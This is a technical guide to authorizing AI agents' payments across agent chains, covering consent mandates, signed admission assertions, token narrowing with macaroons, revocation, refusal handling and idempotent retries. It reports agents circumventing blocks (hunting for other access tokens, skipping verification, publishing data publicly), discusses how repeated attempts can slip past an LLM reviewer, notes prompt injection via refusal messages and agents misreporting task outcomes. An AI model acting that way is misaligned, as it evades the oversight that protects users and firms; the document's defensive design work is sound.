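People who don't want to approve every predictable payment can give standing consent, agreeing in advance to actions that meet stated conditions. AP2 supports this in its mode for absent users. The user signs "open" mandates that contain constraints and the agent's public key. Later, the agent signs the final mandates with its own key, and verifiers check that the purchase meets the constraints. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

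The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule prevents the agent from making several purchases with one consent, but it relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful verifier would keep its own record of used mandates, but two verifiers that do not share records could still each accept the same mandate.

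SUDP lets the user set how many times an approval can be used. A single use suits payments, while unlimited use creates a standing grant, which Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk, repeated tasks such as reading an inbox. The agent can then trigger the operation any number of times until the grant expires. The custodian must also keep the means of unlocking the credential available until then, which gives an attacker more time to reach it.

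Standing consent can reasonably replace approval of each action when the person can describe the future action almost as precisely as an approval screen would, and can accept the largest loss the terms allow. Suppose Priya agrees to one rent payment of exactly €1,200 a month to the landlord's current account until the end of the year. With 12 payments left, the agent could send at most €14,400, all of it to a landlord the firm owes. A notice before each payment would let her stop it if the lease ended early, and a new account number would require fresh consent.

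Agreement to "any supplier invoice up to €10,000" would be much weaker. Priya would not know the payees, amounts or number of payments, so her signature would add little to the limits in the firm's policy.

The firm's current policy requires consent to each individual transfer above €1,000, so even the rent arrangement would need a new rule. That rule should not accidentally remove the ban on unattended transfers. The records should also label each rent payment as made under standing consent, because an auditor who reads "approved by Priya" might otherwise think she reviewed it that day.

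## Passing the decision through other agents to the system that acts

Priya has approved the payment of invoice 1182, so the gateway can admit the request. The request will reach the bank through the payments agent, which belongs to another company and could change it on the way. The firm therefore needs a record of its decision that the payments agent can pass on but cannot alter or use for a different payment.

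The most direct proposal for such a record is the Intent Admission Assertion, which Jiang published in June 2026. It is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed statements made up of named fields. In the design Jiang and colleagues presented in their IETF talk, the bank receives an access token, the assertion and the request. The access token allows the payments agent to call the transfer service, and the assertion shows that the firm admitted this particular payment.

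### The assertion for invoice 1182

Suppose Priya approves the payment at 14:08 and the gateway signs the assertion at once. Its main fields would be:

| Field | Value for invoice 1182 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The firm's gateway | Identifies whose signature the bank must verify |
| `aud` (audience) | The bank's transfer service | Prevents use at another service |
| `iat` and `exp` (issue and expiry) | 14:08 and 14:10 | Limit how long the assertion works |
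| `jti` (unique identifier) | A random value | Lets the bank recognize a second use |
| `cnf` (presenter's key) | A hash of the payments agent's public key | Makes a stolen copy useless without the secret key |
| `intent_ref` | A digest of the request | Ties the assertion to this request |
| `originator` | The purchasing agent, running in the foreground | Preserves the verified origin |
| `presenter` | The payments agent, in "delegated" mode | Names the party that may deliver the assertion |
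| `actions` and `locations` | A transfer, at the bank's transfer service | Limit what the bank may do |
| `decision` | "admit" | Records the outcome |
| `consent_required` and `consent` | True, with Priya's confirmation at 14:08 and a reference to the terms | Show that the firm obtained the consent it needed |
| `constraints` | At most €4,800, to Hallberg Paper's registered account | Carry limits for later checks |

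Jiang recommends a short lifetime for the assertion but doesn't specify a length. The sample assertion in the draft lasts two minutes. If the firm holds each payment for an hour so that Priya can cancel it, the gateway should sign the assertion only when the hold ends. The consent has its own timestamp, so the bank can still see how old the approval is.

The decision is always "admit", because a refused or escalated request produces no assertion. The consent field also records how the person agreed, such as "user confirmation" for invoice 1182 or "prior grant" for the monthly rent payment that Priya approved in advance. An optional reference can point to further evidence, such as her passkey signature, but the draft does not require the bank to fetch it.

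### Why the request needs a standard form

A digest is the short value that a hash function computes from a message. The function works on exact characters, so harmless differences in formatting change the result. The purchasing agent might write its request like this, with an invented account number:

```
{"invoice": "1182", "amountCents": 480000, "currency": "EUR", "account": "40017732"}
```

Another program could read the request and write it out again in a different order:

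```
{"account":"40017732","amountCents":480000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"1182"}
```

Both lines describe the same payment, but their digests would differ. The draft therefore requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one fixed way. The gateway and the bank both convert the request to the form shown in the second line before hashing it, so they get the same digest.

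If the payments agent changes the account to 40017739, the standard form changes by one character and the bank computes a different digest. The agent cannot put the new digest into the assertion without invalidating the gateway's signature. If the hash function is sound, the agent also has no practical way to find another request with the original digest. Every implementation must support SHA-256, and none may use the older MD5 or SHA-1. For requests in formats other than JSON, the gateway hashes the exact bytes it received.

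Two requests that mean the same thing but are worded differently have different standard forms. If the payments agent rewrites a request in the bank's format, it must therefore send the original as well, as with an HTTP message signature. If the gateway fills in the account from a supplier number, it must do so before computing the digest.

### Direct and delegated presentation

In direct presentation, the originator itself delivers the assertion. The purchasing agent would connect to the bank, and the assertion would contain the purchasing agent's key. In delegated presentation, another party delivers the assertion, which contains that party's key but still names the purchasing agent as the originator.

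Invoice 1182 needs the delegated form. The payments agent proves to the bank that it holds the secret key, and the bank checks that this agent is the named presenter.

Each assertion names only one presenter. If the payments company hands the transfer to a second agent with its own key, the bank must reject that agent. Either the payments agent has to make the call itself, or the gateway has to issue a new assertion. This restriction makes sense for payments, but it would be awkward in a long chain of agents.

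### The bank's seven checks

Before making the transfer, the bank must complete seven checks and refuse the payment if any of them fails:

| Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| 1. The signature is valid and the issuer is a gateway the bank trusts | Someone forges an assertion or edits a real one |
| 2. The audience includes this service and the assertion has not expired | Someone uses an assertion meant for another service, or an old one |
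| 3. The caller holds the presenter's key and is the named presenter | Another program uses a stolen assertion |
| 4. The bank has not accepted this identifier before | Someone replays the assertion to trigger a second payment |
| 5. The digest matches the request | The payments agent attaches the assertion to a request with another account number |
| 6. The action and all its parameters are within the admitted scope and constraints | The payments agent keeps the original request but asks the bank for €9,800 |
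| 7. Evidence of consent is present if the assertion marks consent as required | A faulty gateway admits the payment without the required consent |

The fifth and sixth checks are both necessary because the payments agent may rewrite the request. The fifth confirms that the bank has the request the gateway admitted, and the sixth confirms that the transfer the bank is about to make stays within that request.

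The draft does not define names for the constraints, so the firm and the bank have to agree on the names. If the bank cannot interpret a constraint, it must refuse the payment unless its policy explicitly permits ignoring that constraint. A bank should not make such an exception for limits on amounts or accounts.

The bank runs the seventh check only if the gateway marks consent as required, so a faulty gateway could cause the bank to skip it. As an extra precaution, the draft allows the bank to apply its own copy of the firm's policy, which would show that a transfer of €4,800 needs consent.

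### Weaknesses of the assertion

The design depends heavily on the gateway's signing key. An attacker who controls the gateway can assert any originator, payment and consent, and all seven checks will pass. Jiang requires operators to protect and rotate the key and be able to revoke it, and recommends that the bank restrict which originators each gateway may vouch for. With its own copy of the policy, the bank would still stop a €12,000 transfer, but it might accept a €9,800 transfer to a registered supplier with invented consent. To detect the invented consent, the bank would need evidence the gateway cannot produce, such as a signature from Priya's passkey.

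Replay protection can fail when an assertion has several audiences. Suppose the gateway addresses one assertion to both the bank's main transfer service and a backup. If the two services keep separate lists of used identifiers, the payments agent can present the assertion to each, and Hallberg Paper is paid twice, receiving €9,600 in total. To prevent this, the services must share their lists until the assertion expires, or the gateway must address the assertion to only one of them.

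The digest still matches if Hallberg Paper has overcharged and nobody has noticed, so a correct digest does not show that the payment is wise.

The signature also does not hide the assertion's contents. The payments company can read which agent made the request and when Priya approved it, so the firm should encrypt the assertion if it contains anything sensitive.

The proposal is an early individual draft that the IETF's OAuth working group has not adopted, although its header names the group. It expires on 25 December 2026, and the June version appears to be the latest. Jiang and colleagues have released a demonstration program for Windows, macOS and Linux. According to their talk, it rejects replayed assertions and edited decisions, and its policy denies high-risk requests from background programs. They built both sides of the exchange, so the demonstration cannot show that independent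 developers would interpret the draft in the same way.

There are also alternatives to the assertion. Williams (2026), in *The Intent Token*, proposes tying each action to signed limits that a person has declared. In Rosomakho's (2026) proposal, the process starts with the protected service, here the bank, which issues a challenge for the operation. The payments agent takes the challenge to an authorization server, which obtains any approval needed and issues an access token that describes the approved operation. The bank can then use its existing token checks instead of supporting a new format, but the payment requires an extra exchange.

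### Chains in which agents rewrite the task

The assertion works well when the payments agent delivers a fixed request. Many agents also rewrite what they receive. For example, one agent may turn "restock the office" into a list of purchases, and another may turn each purchase into a payment. Jiang and colleagues warn that the original meaning may be impossible to recover from the final instruction. They divide the parties in such a chain into three roles:

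| Role | Example | What it does with the task | Check against the original limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A proxy between the gateway and the payments agent | Verifies the record and forwards the task unchanged | None |
| Transforming hop | The payments agent, when it plans or rewrites the task | Keeps or reduces the authority, then binds the new version to a record linked to the previous one | Compares its result with the limits |
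| Execution endpoint | The bank | Performs the action or refuses | Always compares the final action with the limits |

The original limits have to be passed on with the task, because a later agent may not receive the conversation that contains them. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, which Jiang and colleagues use as an illustration, each agent in a sequence receives the previous agent's full conversation by default, but developers can choose to pass on only its reply. Suppose they do, and the firm tells the first agent to pay suppliers only at their registered accounts. If that agent replies, "Pay Hallberg Paper €4,800," the second agent receives the payment instruction without the restriction.

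Limits can also disappear when software turns a policy into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential contains only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service lacks the information to reject a message to Bob.

They require that the controls allow nothing the policy forbids, which they write as α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects those controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. If the policy allows only a transfer of €4,800 to Hallberg Paper, a credential for "transfers" fails this test unless another check enforces the amount and recipient.

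Narrowing also applies at each handover. If Aᵢ is the set of actions allowed after hop i, then Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ must hold. An agent authorized to pay €4,800 can authorize the next agent to pay that amount or less, but not €9,800. Surapani and colleagues found several proposals that follow this rule, but they describe the agreement as a shared intuition among a few early sources, not a settled consensus. There is still no settled way to state a task's limits precisely enough for software while keeping them understandable to users.

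Narrowing does not limit the total when a task branches. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item lets two purchasing agents buy one each, and together they buy two. A shared total, like the gateway's daily totals for suppliers, would prevent this.

### How tokens carry and narrow authority

#### Token exchange

OAuth has a standard for passing authority along, called token exchange. An agent gives its current token to an authorization server and asks for another, perhaps for a different service or with fewer permissions. The new token can name the agent now acting for the user, and the entry for that agent can list earlier ones. The server's policy determines how much authority the new token carries.

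*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the entries for earlier agents are only informational and that the standard does not define how to preserve or validate the path. A bank could therefore receive a valid token with an incomplete list of earlier agents. The paper proposes six ways to record the path, including some that reveal only part of it to the recipient.

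#### Transaction tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) adapts token exchange for calls within a trust domain, a group of systems with common security controls and policies. When a request enters the domain, the receiving service exchanges the caller's access token for a transaction token. The new token identifies the transaction, its purpose, and the user or program that started the request, and can include details such as the transaction amount. Each service in the chain verifies the token and forwards it unchanged.

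The service that issues transaction tokens must not grant more authority than the original token allowed, and it must refuse the exchange if it cannot determine what that token allowed. If it later replaces a transaction token, it may reduce the permitted actions but not expand them, and it must preserve the transaction's identifier, its subject (the user or program behind it) and the trust domain.

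Transaction tokens last minutes or less, which limits replay but does not prevent it. A service can refuse an identifier it has already seen, but this is difficult if several copies of the service run without shared records.

The main obstacle for invoice 1182 is that a transaction token is valid only within its own domain. The firm could use one between its internal systems, but the payments company and the bank must not accept it. For calls to another domain, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend a separate OAuth draft on identity chaining, in which the first domain's authorization server issues a grant and the second domain's server exchanges it for a token of its own. Their own draft, on transaction tokens, is more mature than the admission assertion. The OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

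*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the format to chains of agents. The token service issues a replacement token each time the task moves to another agent. Each replacement still identifies the user and the agent that first obtained access, and a separate field records the current agent and the number of handovers. If an agent acts on its own, the token normally names that agent as the subject instead of a user. This is also an individual draft, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

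*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) combines a signed policy with a receipt at every hop and forbids later agents from expanding the policy. The draft expired in October 2026.

#### Macaroons

With the methods above, an agent has to ask a server for a narrower token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The holder adds conditions, known as caveats, and passes the token on. Later holders can add more caveats but cannot remove the earlier ones.

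Surapani and colleagues explain that a planning agent could use caveats to limit a sub-agent to one task, service, recipient or time. The service that checks the macaroon must understand every caveat, or it cannot reliably enforce the limit. CAPMAS, a system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, automatically selects the permissions a task needs and uses macaroons to prevent later agents from expanding them, but a macaroon cannot correct a selection that was too broad at the start.

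The four methods differ mainly in who can narrow the authority and where the result is valid:

| Method | Who can narrow the authority | Use between companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission assertion | The gateway | Possible if the recipient trusts the gateway | Only one presenter for each assertion |
| Token exchange | The authorization server | Possible if the companies' servers trust each other | No defined way to validate the list of earlier agents |
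| Transaction token | The domain's token service | Requires a separate exchange | No automatic protection against replay |
| Macaroon | Any holder | Possible if the recipient can verify it | Anyone with a copy can use it unless a caveat requires a particular key |

### A limit that falls from €10,000 to €4,800

Suppose the bank supports macaroons and issues one for the firm's account, with a limit of €10,000 per transfer. The gateway keeps it. After admitting invoice 1182, the gateway gives the payments agent a restricted version. The payments agent passes this to a worker agent, which prepares the transfer and sends it to the bank:

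| Step | Caveat added | Largest transfer the recipient can request |
|---|---|---|
| The bank issues the macaroon to the gateway | c₁: at most €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Hop 1: the gateway passes it to the payments agent | c₂: at most €4,800, to account 40017732, for invoice 1182, once | €4,800 |
| Hop 2: the payments agent passes it to the worker | c₃: before 14:10 | €4,800 |
| Hop 3: the worker presents it to the bank | None | Not applicable |

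The protection comes from a chain of HMACs, the codes that require the same secret key to create and to check. The bank chooses a secret key K and an identifier. Each step then uses the previous result as the key for the next caveat:

```
s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃)
```

The worker receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier results. When the worker presents what it received, the bank recomputes the chain from K and checks that the final value is s₃. The bank then tests the transfer against every caveat.

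Suppose the worker tries to pay €9,800. If it leaves the caveats unchanged, the transfer exceeds the €4,800 limit. If it changes c₂ to allow €9,800, the bank computes a different final value and rejects the macaroon. If it deletes c₂, it needs s₁ to compute a new final value, but it cannot work backwards from s₃ to s₁. It could add a caveat that allows up to €9,800, but every caveat must hold, so the limit would still be €4,800.

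The payments agent still has s₂, so it could create another version without the time limit it added. An agent can undo its own restrictions but not those it received, so the gateway's €4,800 limit applies to both the payments agent and the worker. The bank also has to record that it has paid invoice 1182, because the HMACs do not prevent a second payment.

The other methods would stop the increase at different points. A transaction-token service would refuse to issue a token for €9,800 before the attempt reached the bank. With an admission assertion, the worker would fail the presenter check. If the payments agent made the call itself, the sixth check would expose the larger amount.

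### Withdrawing authority along the chain

Suppose Priya withdraws her approval at 14:09, one minute after the gateway signed the assertion. The gateway can refuse new requests immediately, but the payments agent already has an assertion that is valid until 14:10. If the bank checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will still make the payment.

Short lifetimes limit this delay, but replacing tokens can extend it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a replacement to outlast the token it replaces and recommend limiting the number of replacements. With five-minute tokens and two replacements, an agent could keep its authority for almost 15 minutes after the firm revoked the user's access token. The token service can prevent this by checking for revocation before each replacement.

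For faster revocation, the bank could check with the gateway that an assertion is still valid just before it pays, or the gateway could send the bank a list of withdrawn identifiers. The first approach makes the bank depend on the gateway being available. The second is faster at the moment of payment, but the bank could still accept a withdrawn assertion until the list arrives. With macaroons, the bank can stop accepting the original identifier, which disables every token derived from it. That would also stop the firm's other payments, so cancelling only invoice 1182 requires a list of withdrawn invoices or tasks.

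Revocation is more complicated when several agents share a helper. The payments agent might also handle payroll for the personnel department. If the firm revokes the purchasing agent's right to use the payments agent, payroll should continue. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that revokes individual links in the record of who delegated authority to whom. A shared agent stays accessible while at least one independent chain of authorization is valid. The bank must still tie each payment to the chain that authorized it, or the payments agent could use its payroll authority to pay an invoice.

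The effect of revocation also depends on how far the work has progressed. Once the payments agent has submitted the transfer, revoking that agent's credential does not cancel it, and the firm may have to ask for a refund. Revocation also does not erase the invoice details that the payments company has already received.

Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn that authority has been revoked among the unresolved problems of work between organizations. Until a common method exists, the firm should agree on a time limit with the payments company and the bank, and test it with a harmless request. It should also revoke any remaining authority as soon as a task is complete, because an unexpired token may still work.

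## Rejecting, escalating and retrying requests

When a check on a request fails, the gateway can reject the request, ask for what is missing, let the agent send a narrower request, or escalate to a person. The right choice depends on what could correct the failure:

| Failure | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or unverifiable origin | Reject | No approval can show which program sent the request. A genuine agent with an expired certificate can renew it and try again |
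| Known originator without permission | Reject, and accept a narrower request if one would still do the job. Otherwise escalate to someone who can change the rule | Priya cannot waive the firm's limits |
| Disallowed execution context | Reject for now, and let the agent keep a draft until a user is present | The payment may be fine, but nobody is there to notice a mistake |
| Missing consent | Ask Priya | She can supply the only thing missing |
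| Refused consent | Reject, and do not ask another approver | Priya has answered |
| Expired approval | Repeat the policy check, then ask again with current terms | The facts may have changed |
| Policy service unavailable | Reject for now | The gateway cannot tell whether the firm allows the payment |

Narrowing a request suits permissions that come in degrees. An agent that isn't allowed to read every supplier record can ask for one record instead. Narrowing rarely suits payments, since paying €10,000 of a €12,000 invoice leaves a part payment that nobody requested. The gateway also should not reduce an amount itself, because the agent signed the original terms and Priya consented to them.

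If Priya refuses a payment, her refusal has to be final for that payment. If the agent could go on to ask a second approver and then a third, it would need only one careless person to get the payment approved. A corrected invoice counts as a new request.

### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it blocks an action whenever it cannot complete a check, and fails open if it lets the action through. Anthropic's *permission modes* page in the Claude Code documentation describes a reviewer that fails closed. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it can stop the agent's turn. Payment checks also need to fail closed, because otherwise an attacker could bypass them by overloading the policy service.

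The disruption depends on how often the service fails and how much work relies on it. Priya handles about 20 payments above €1,000 a week, or 1,000 in a working year of 50 weeks. If the service were down for 0.1% of that time, the firm would delay about one payment a year. An agent that makes 1,000 tool calls an hour would lose far more calls, and its work would stop completely during each outage.

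The firm can reduce the harm from outages by running a second copy of the service and letting staff pay urgent invoices on the bank's website. But if staff pay an invoice manually while the agent's refused request is still in a queue, the gateway may admit the request after the outage and pay the invoice again. The gateway should discard transfers that it refused during an outage, and the agent should check whether the invoice is still open before it sends a new request.

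### How MCP and A2A express a refusal

#### MCP's request for wider scope

Model Context Protocol uses three HTTP status codes for authorization errors. Code 401 means that the client needs a token or has sent an invalid one, 403 means that its permissions are insufficient, and 400 means that the authorization request is malformed. A 403 response can include a challenge that tells the client which scopes it needs. Suppose the purchasing agent's token covers only reading invoices and the agent requests a transfer:

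1. The gateway returns code 403 with the error "insufficient_scope" and the scopes that the transfer requires. It should list them all at once, so that Priya does not have to approve them one by one. It can add a description in ordinary language.
2. The client combines these scopes with the ones it requested earlier.
3. It asks the authorization server for a new token, which may involve Priya's approval.
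4. It repeats the transfer request with the new token. After a few failures, it should treat the refusal as permanent.

Combining the scopes lets the client keep permissions it still needs, but one refused call can then leave the agent with more authority for every later call. The specification allows clients to handle the error in other ways, so the firm's agent could obtain a separate, short-lived token for payments.

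The gateway should send this challenge only when a wider scope would solve the problem. If it sent one for a €12,000 transfer, Priya might approve broader access and the policy would still refuse the payment. The challenge also does not obtain her consent to a particular transfer. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, points out that MCP's procedure does not check how recently or how strongly a person proved their identity. That is covered by a separate standard, RFC 9470, which MCP's authorization rules do not include.

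Some clients may not support step-up consent properly. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the Cursor code editor reported that the editor showed the error but offered no way to grant the missing scope. The user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process.

#### A2A's task states

A2A reports a refusal through the state of a task. Three of its states matter here, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines each of them:

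| State | Meaning | Example | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to perform the task, either at the start or later | The payments agent does not accept work for this account | No |
| Authorization required | The agent lacks a credential or approval | The bank wants an approval that the payments agent does not have | Yes |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the user | The request does not include an invoice number | Yes |

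Google Cloud describes the second state as a need for authentication. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, defines it more broadly to include destructive actions that need a person's approval.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a rejected task accepts no further messages, so if the payments agent rejects a task that lacked only an approval, the purchasing agent has to start a new task.

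When the payments agent pauses its task for authorization, the purchasing agent can pause the task that depends on it, and the request can pass back along the chain of agents until it reaches Priya. But AGNTCY points out that A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The current draft also forbids agents from treating the change of state as authorization. A credential obtained during the pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task. The firm still needs the admission assertion, or something similar, to tie Priya's answer to one payment.

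Software may also hide the difference between these states. Corti, whose product supports A2A, reports both "rejected" and "authorization required" as "failed" over one of its two connection types, with a message explaining why. An agent that automatically repeats failed tasks could then keep resending a payment that somebody has refused. This difference between connection types also seems to conflict with A2A's requirement that they all be functionally equivalent (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

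### How much a refusal should reveal

An agent that gets no reason for a refusal may try to work around it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching files for other access tokens, and another that retried a failed deployment with an option that skipped verification. In a third case, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

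When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without evading the block. Anthropic says that in most sessions the reason is only the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without an explanation of how the reviewer reached its decision.

The firm could have the gateway explain a rejection in more detail once it has verified the sender. If the origin check fails, the gateway returns the same short message for an unknown name, a bad signature and a reused number, so an attacker cannot find out which names are on the register. A genuine agent can still check whether its certificate has expired by reading the expiry date in it. If the check succeeds, the gateway can return a specific code, such as "supplier not registered", and the next step. The gateway should log the full explanation in either case.

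A2A Protocol specifies a similar rule for tasks. The agent returns the same error when a task does not exist as when the caller is not allowed to access it. The agent must check access before it runs any query that could reveal whether the task exists.

Hiding a numerical limit offers less protection. Even if each refusal shows only that the amount was too high, an attacker can find any whole-euro limit up to €16,000 in 14 attempts by halving the range each time. For the €12,000 payment, the gateway may as well tell the purchasing agent that the amount exceeds its limit and that the finance manager can help. The gateway should rely on the daily supplier total to stop a payment split into smaller amounts.

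A refusal message can also carry an attack, because the model reads it like any other tool result. A malicious server could return an error that tells the agent to send a password. The firm's gateway should use fixed refusal messages and not copy invoice text into them.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Repeating a rejected request can succeed when the reviewer is a language model, because its verdict may vary between attempts, unlike that of fixed rules. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands. If each attempt were independent, the chance of getting at least one past the reviewer would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, in three attempts and about 90% in 20. These figures are likely too high, since similar commands probably tend to get the same verdict, but the risk is still reason to limit the number of attempts.

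Claude Code switches from automatic review to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The limit of 20 is necessary because an agent can avoid the limit of three by mixing harmless actions with its attempts. Users cannot change either limit. According to Anthropic, the total count lasts for the whole session and resets only after it triggers a return to prompting. Automatic review resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

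This safeguard depends on the user noticing that something is wrong, and Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A prompt after repeated blocks should therefore differ from an ordinary one. It could list the blocked attempts and the reason for each block, so the user can judge the pattern as well as the latest action.

When Claude Code runs non-interactively and has no way to ask a person, it refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work. Anthropic earlier described the software as ending the run instead. Continuing preserves useful work, but the agent can also keep looking for another way to carry out the refused action.

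### Who receives an escalation

An escalation should go to someone who can resolve the specific failure. If every refusal went to Priya, she would receive questions about suppliers and limits that she has no authority to answer. The firm might use these rules:

| Problem | Recipient | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing consent | Priya | Until 17:00 | The request expires, and the agent may ask once more the next working day |
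| Supplier missing from the register | The employee who maintains the register | Two working days | The request expires, and Priya receives a notice |
| Amount above €10,000 | The finance manager | Two working days | The request expires, and Priya receives a notice |
| Repeated requests with a forged origin | Security staff | None, since the gateway has already rejected them | The gateway continues to reject them |

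If Priya doesn't reply, the gateway must never treat that as approval, because an attacker could then wait until she went on holiday. She may not have seen the request, so the gateway shouldn't treat it as refused either. It should record it as expired and allow one more request. When an invoice is due soon, a reminder helps, as does a named deputy with the same authority.

AGNTCY's approval system sends a notification to a registered device and holds the call briefly. A2A's paused tasks suit longer waits because the agents do not have to keep a connection open. AGNTCY suggests combining the two, so that a call needing approval pauses the task instead of failing. The approver could then see both the original goal and the action proposed by an agent further down the chain.

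Ghumare explains that under A2A, a request to send a message normally returns once the task finishes or pauses. The purchasing agent can then poll for changes or wait for a notification. It should expect some notifications to arrive twice, so a second "approved" must not trigger a second payment.

### When the bank's reply does not arrive

Suppose the payments agent sends the €4,800 transfer and the connection fails before the bank's reply arrives. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the transfer and only its reply was lost. The payments agent gets the same timeout either way. If it retries, Hallberg Paper could receive €9,600.

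The usual remedy is a unique operation identifier, often called an idempotency key:

1. The gateway creates one identifier for the payment of invoice 1182 and stores it before anyone sends the request.
2. The payments agent includes this identifier in the transfer request and in every retry.
3. The bank records the identifier and makes the transfer in a single step, so two simultaneous copies cannot both succeed.
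4. If the identifier arrives again with the same terms, the bank returns the earlier result without paying. If the terms differ, it refuses the request.

The bank has to keep its list of identifiers for longer than anyone might retry. If each attempt had a new identifier, the bank would treat each attempt as a separate payment. The gateway's assertion should therefore cover the identifier, so that the payments agent cannot replace it.

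The bank can use the assertion's own identifier to refuse a second copy, but that refusal does not show whether the first transfer succeeded. To retry safely, the gateway issues a new assertion with the same operation identifier.

### Single-use grants in KedgeFlow

Some services do not support operation identifiers. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, propose a design in which the gateway refuses to send the same authorized action twice. Applied to invoice 1182, it works as follows:

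1. A trusted controller checks the request and issues a signed grant for the exact payment. The grant refers to an allowance that works only once. If the controller replaces an unused grant, the new one shares the old allowance.
2. The gateway compares the request with the grant. If anything differs, it refuses the request without using the allowance.
3. It claims the allowance in a shared database. Only one request can succeed, even if several arrive together.
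4. It obtains a credential for the bank, which the agent never receives.
5. Just before sending the payment, it checks the expiry time and the current policy again. If this check fails, the allowance remains used.
6. It sends the payment and records the result. If it cannot establish the result, it records "Unknown" and does not restore the allowance.

He and Yu tested the shared database with 32 or 128 simultaneous requests for each allowance. Exactly one request succeeded for each of the 82 allowances, out of 6,560 requests in total. In a separate test, 32 identical calls to the gateway produced one change in a simulated target system and 31 refusals.

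Another test covered a lost reply, where the simulated system made the change and then returned an error. The gateway recorded the result as unknown and refused a second call, even though it had a new request identifier. When the test policy was deliberately too permissive, the gateway carried out a harmful action, because making a grant single-use does not stop the policy from approving something harmful.

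These tests support the basic mechanism but leave practical questions open. Everything ran on one computer, the target was simulated, and some of the identity and policy inputs were artificial. He and Yu did not test crashes, but they worked out from the code what a crash would leave behind:

| When the gateway crashes | What its record shows | Has the bank paid? |
|---|---|---|
| After claiming the allowance, before obtaining the bank credential | Claimed but not sent | No |
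| After obtaining the credential, before the final check | Claimed but not sent | No |
| After the final check, before contacting the bank | Cleared for sending | No |
| After contacting the bank, before receiving a reply | Cleared for sending | Possibly |
| After receiving the reply, before saving it | Cleared for sending | Possibly, and the gateway has lost the reply |

The record is the same in the last three cases, so it doesn't show the gateway whether the bank has paid. Even "claimed but not sent" does not rule out a later payment, because another process may still be working on it.

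The design also limits each allowance rather than each invoice, so if the purchasing agent requests payment of invoice 1182 again and the controller issues a second allowance, the gateway treats the request as a new payment. The controller must therefore check whether an earlier request for the same invoice is still open.

A single-use grant requires less support from the bank than an operation identifier does, but it may leave an invoice unpaid until somebody investigates. The firm can use the grant to stop uncontrolled retries and the identifier to make a deliberate retry safe.

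### Withdrawing permission after a lost reply

Suppose the payments agent sends the transfer at 14:09, the reply does not arrive, and Priya withdraws her approval a few seconds later. The gateway refuses any retry because the transfer no longer has valid consent, but the bank may already have completed it.

If the firm marks the payment as cancelled, Priya may believe that the money is still in the account. A colleague might later find the invoice open and pay it by hand. The correct status is "approval withdrawn, outcome unknown", and the gateway should resolve it without sending the transfer again:

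1. It asks the bank about the operation identifier, using a credential that can only read payment records. This credential has to remain valid after the firm revokes the permission to pay.
2. If the bank confirms the transfer, the gateway records it as paid. Priya can then ask for a refund.
3. If the bank confirms that it has not paid and will not process the request later, the gateway closes the payment. A new attempt needs a new policy check and new consent.
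4. If the bank reports the transfer as pending or does not answer, the status stays unknown. A person then checks the account statement or contacts the bank.

A record showing that the bank has not paid yet is not enough for step 3, because a delayed request could still arrive. The bank must refuse an assertion that arrives after it expires at 14:10, but the bank could still process a transfer it accepted before then.

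The payments agent's report is also weak evidence. The agent may mark its task as completed because it sent the request, or as failed because it received no reply. He and Yu accept a result only if evidence from the target matches the particular attempt and grant. In their tests, the software rejected four results with mismatched details and left a pending one as unknown. For invoice 1182, a €4,800 entry on the bank statement would not be enough to confirm payment if the firm owed Hallberg Paper the same sum for another invoice.

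## Recording decisions and testing the checks

A bank statement may show that €4,800 went to Hallberg Paper, but not why the gateway admitted the payment. If somebody disputes the payment of invoice 1182 six months later, an investigator has to reconstruct the decision from whatever the firm recorded at the time.

### What a decision record contains

Surapani and colleagues recommend that a log of tool calls include the user's instruction, the chain of delegation and its scope at the time, the tool's inputs and outputs, the policy decision and matching rule, any approval, and links to the information that influenced the call. The table applies this list to the payment of invoice 1182 and to an overnight job's attempt to pay a smaller invoice with nobody present. The dates and identifiers are fictitious.

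| Field | Admitted request | Refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 50317, 1 December 2026, 14:08 | 50102, 1 December 2026, 02:30 |
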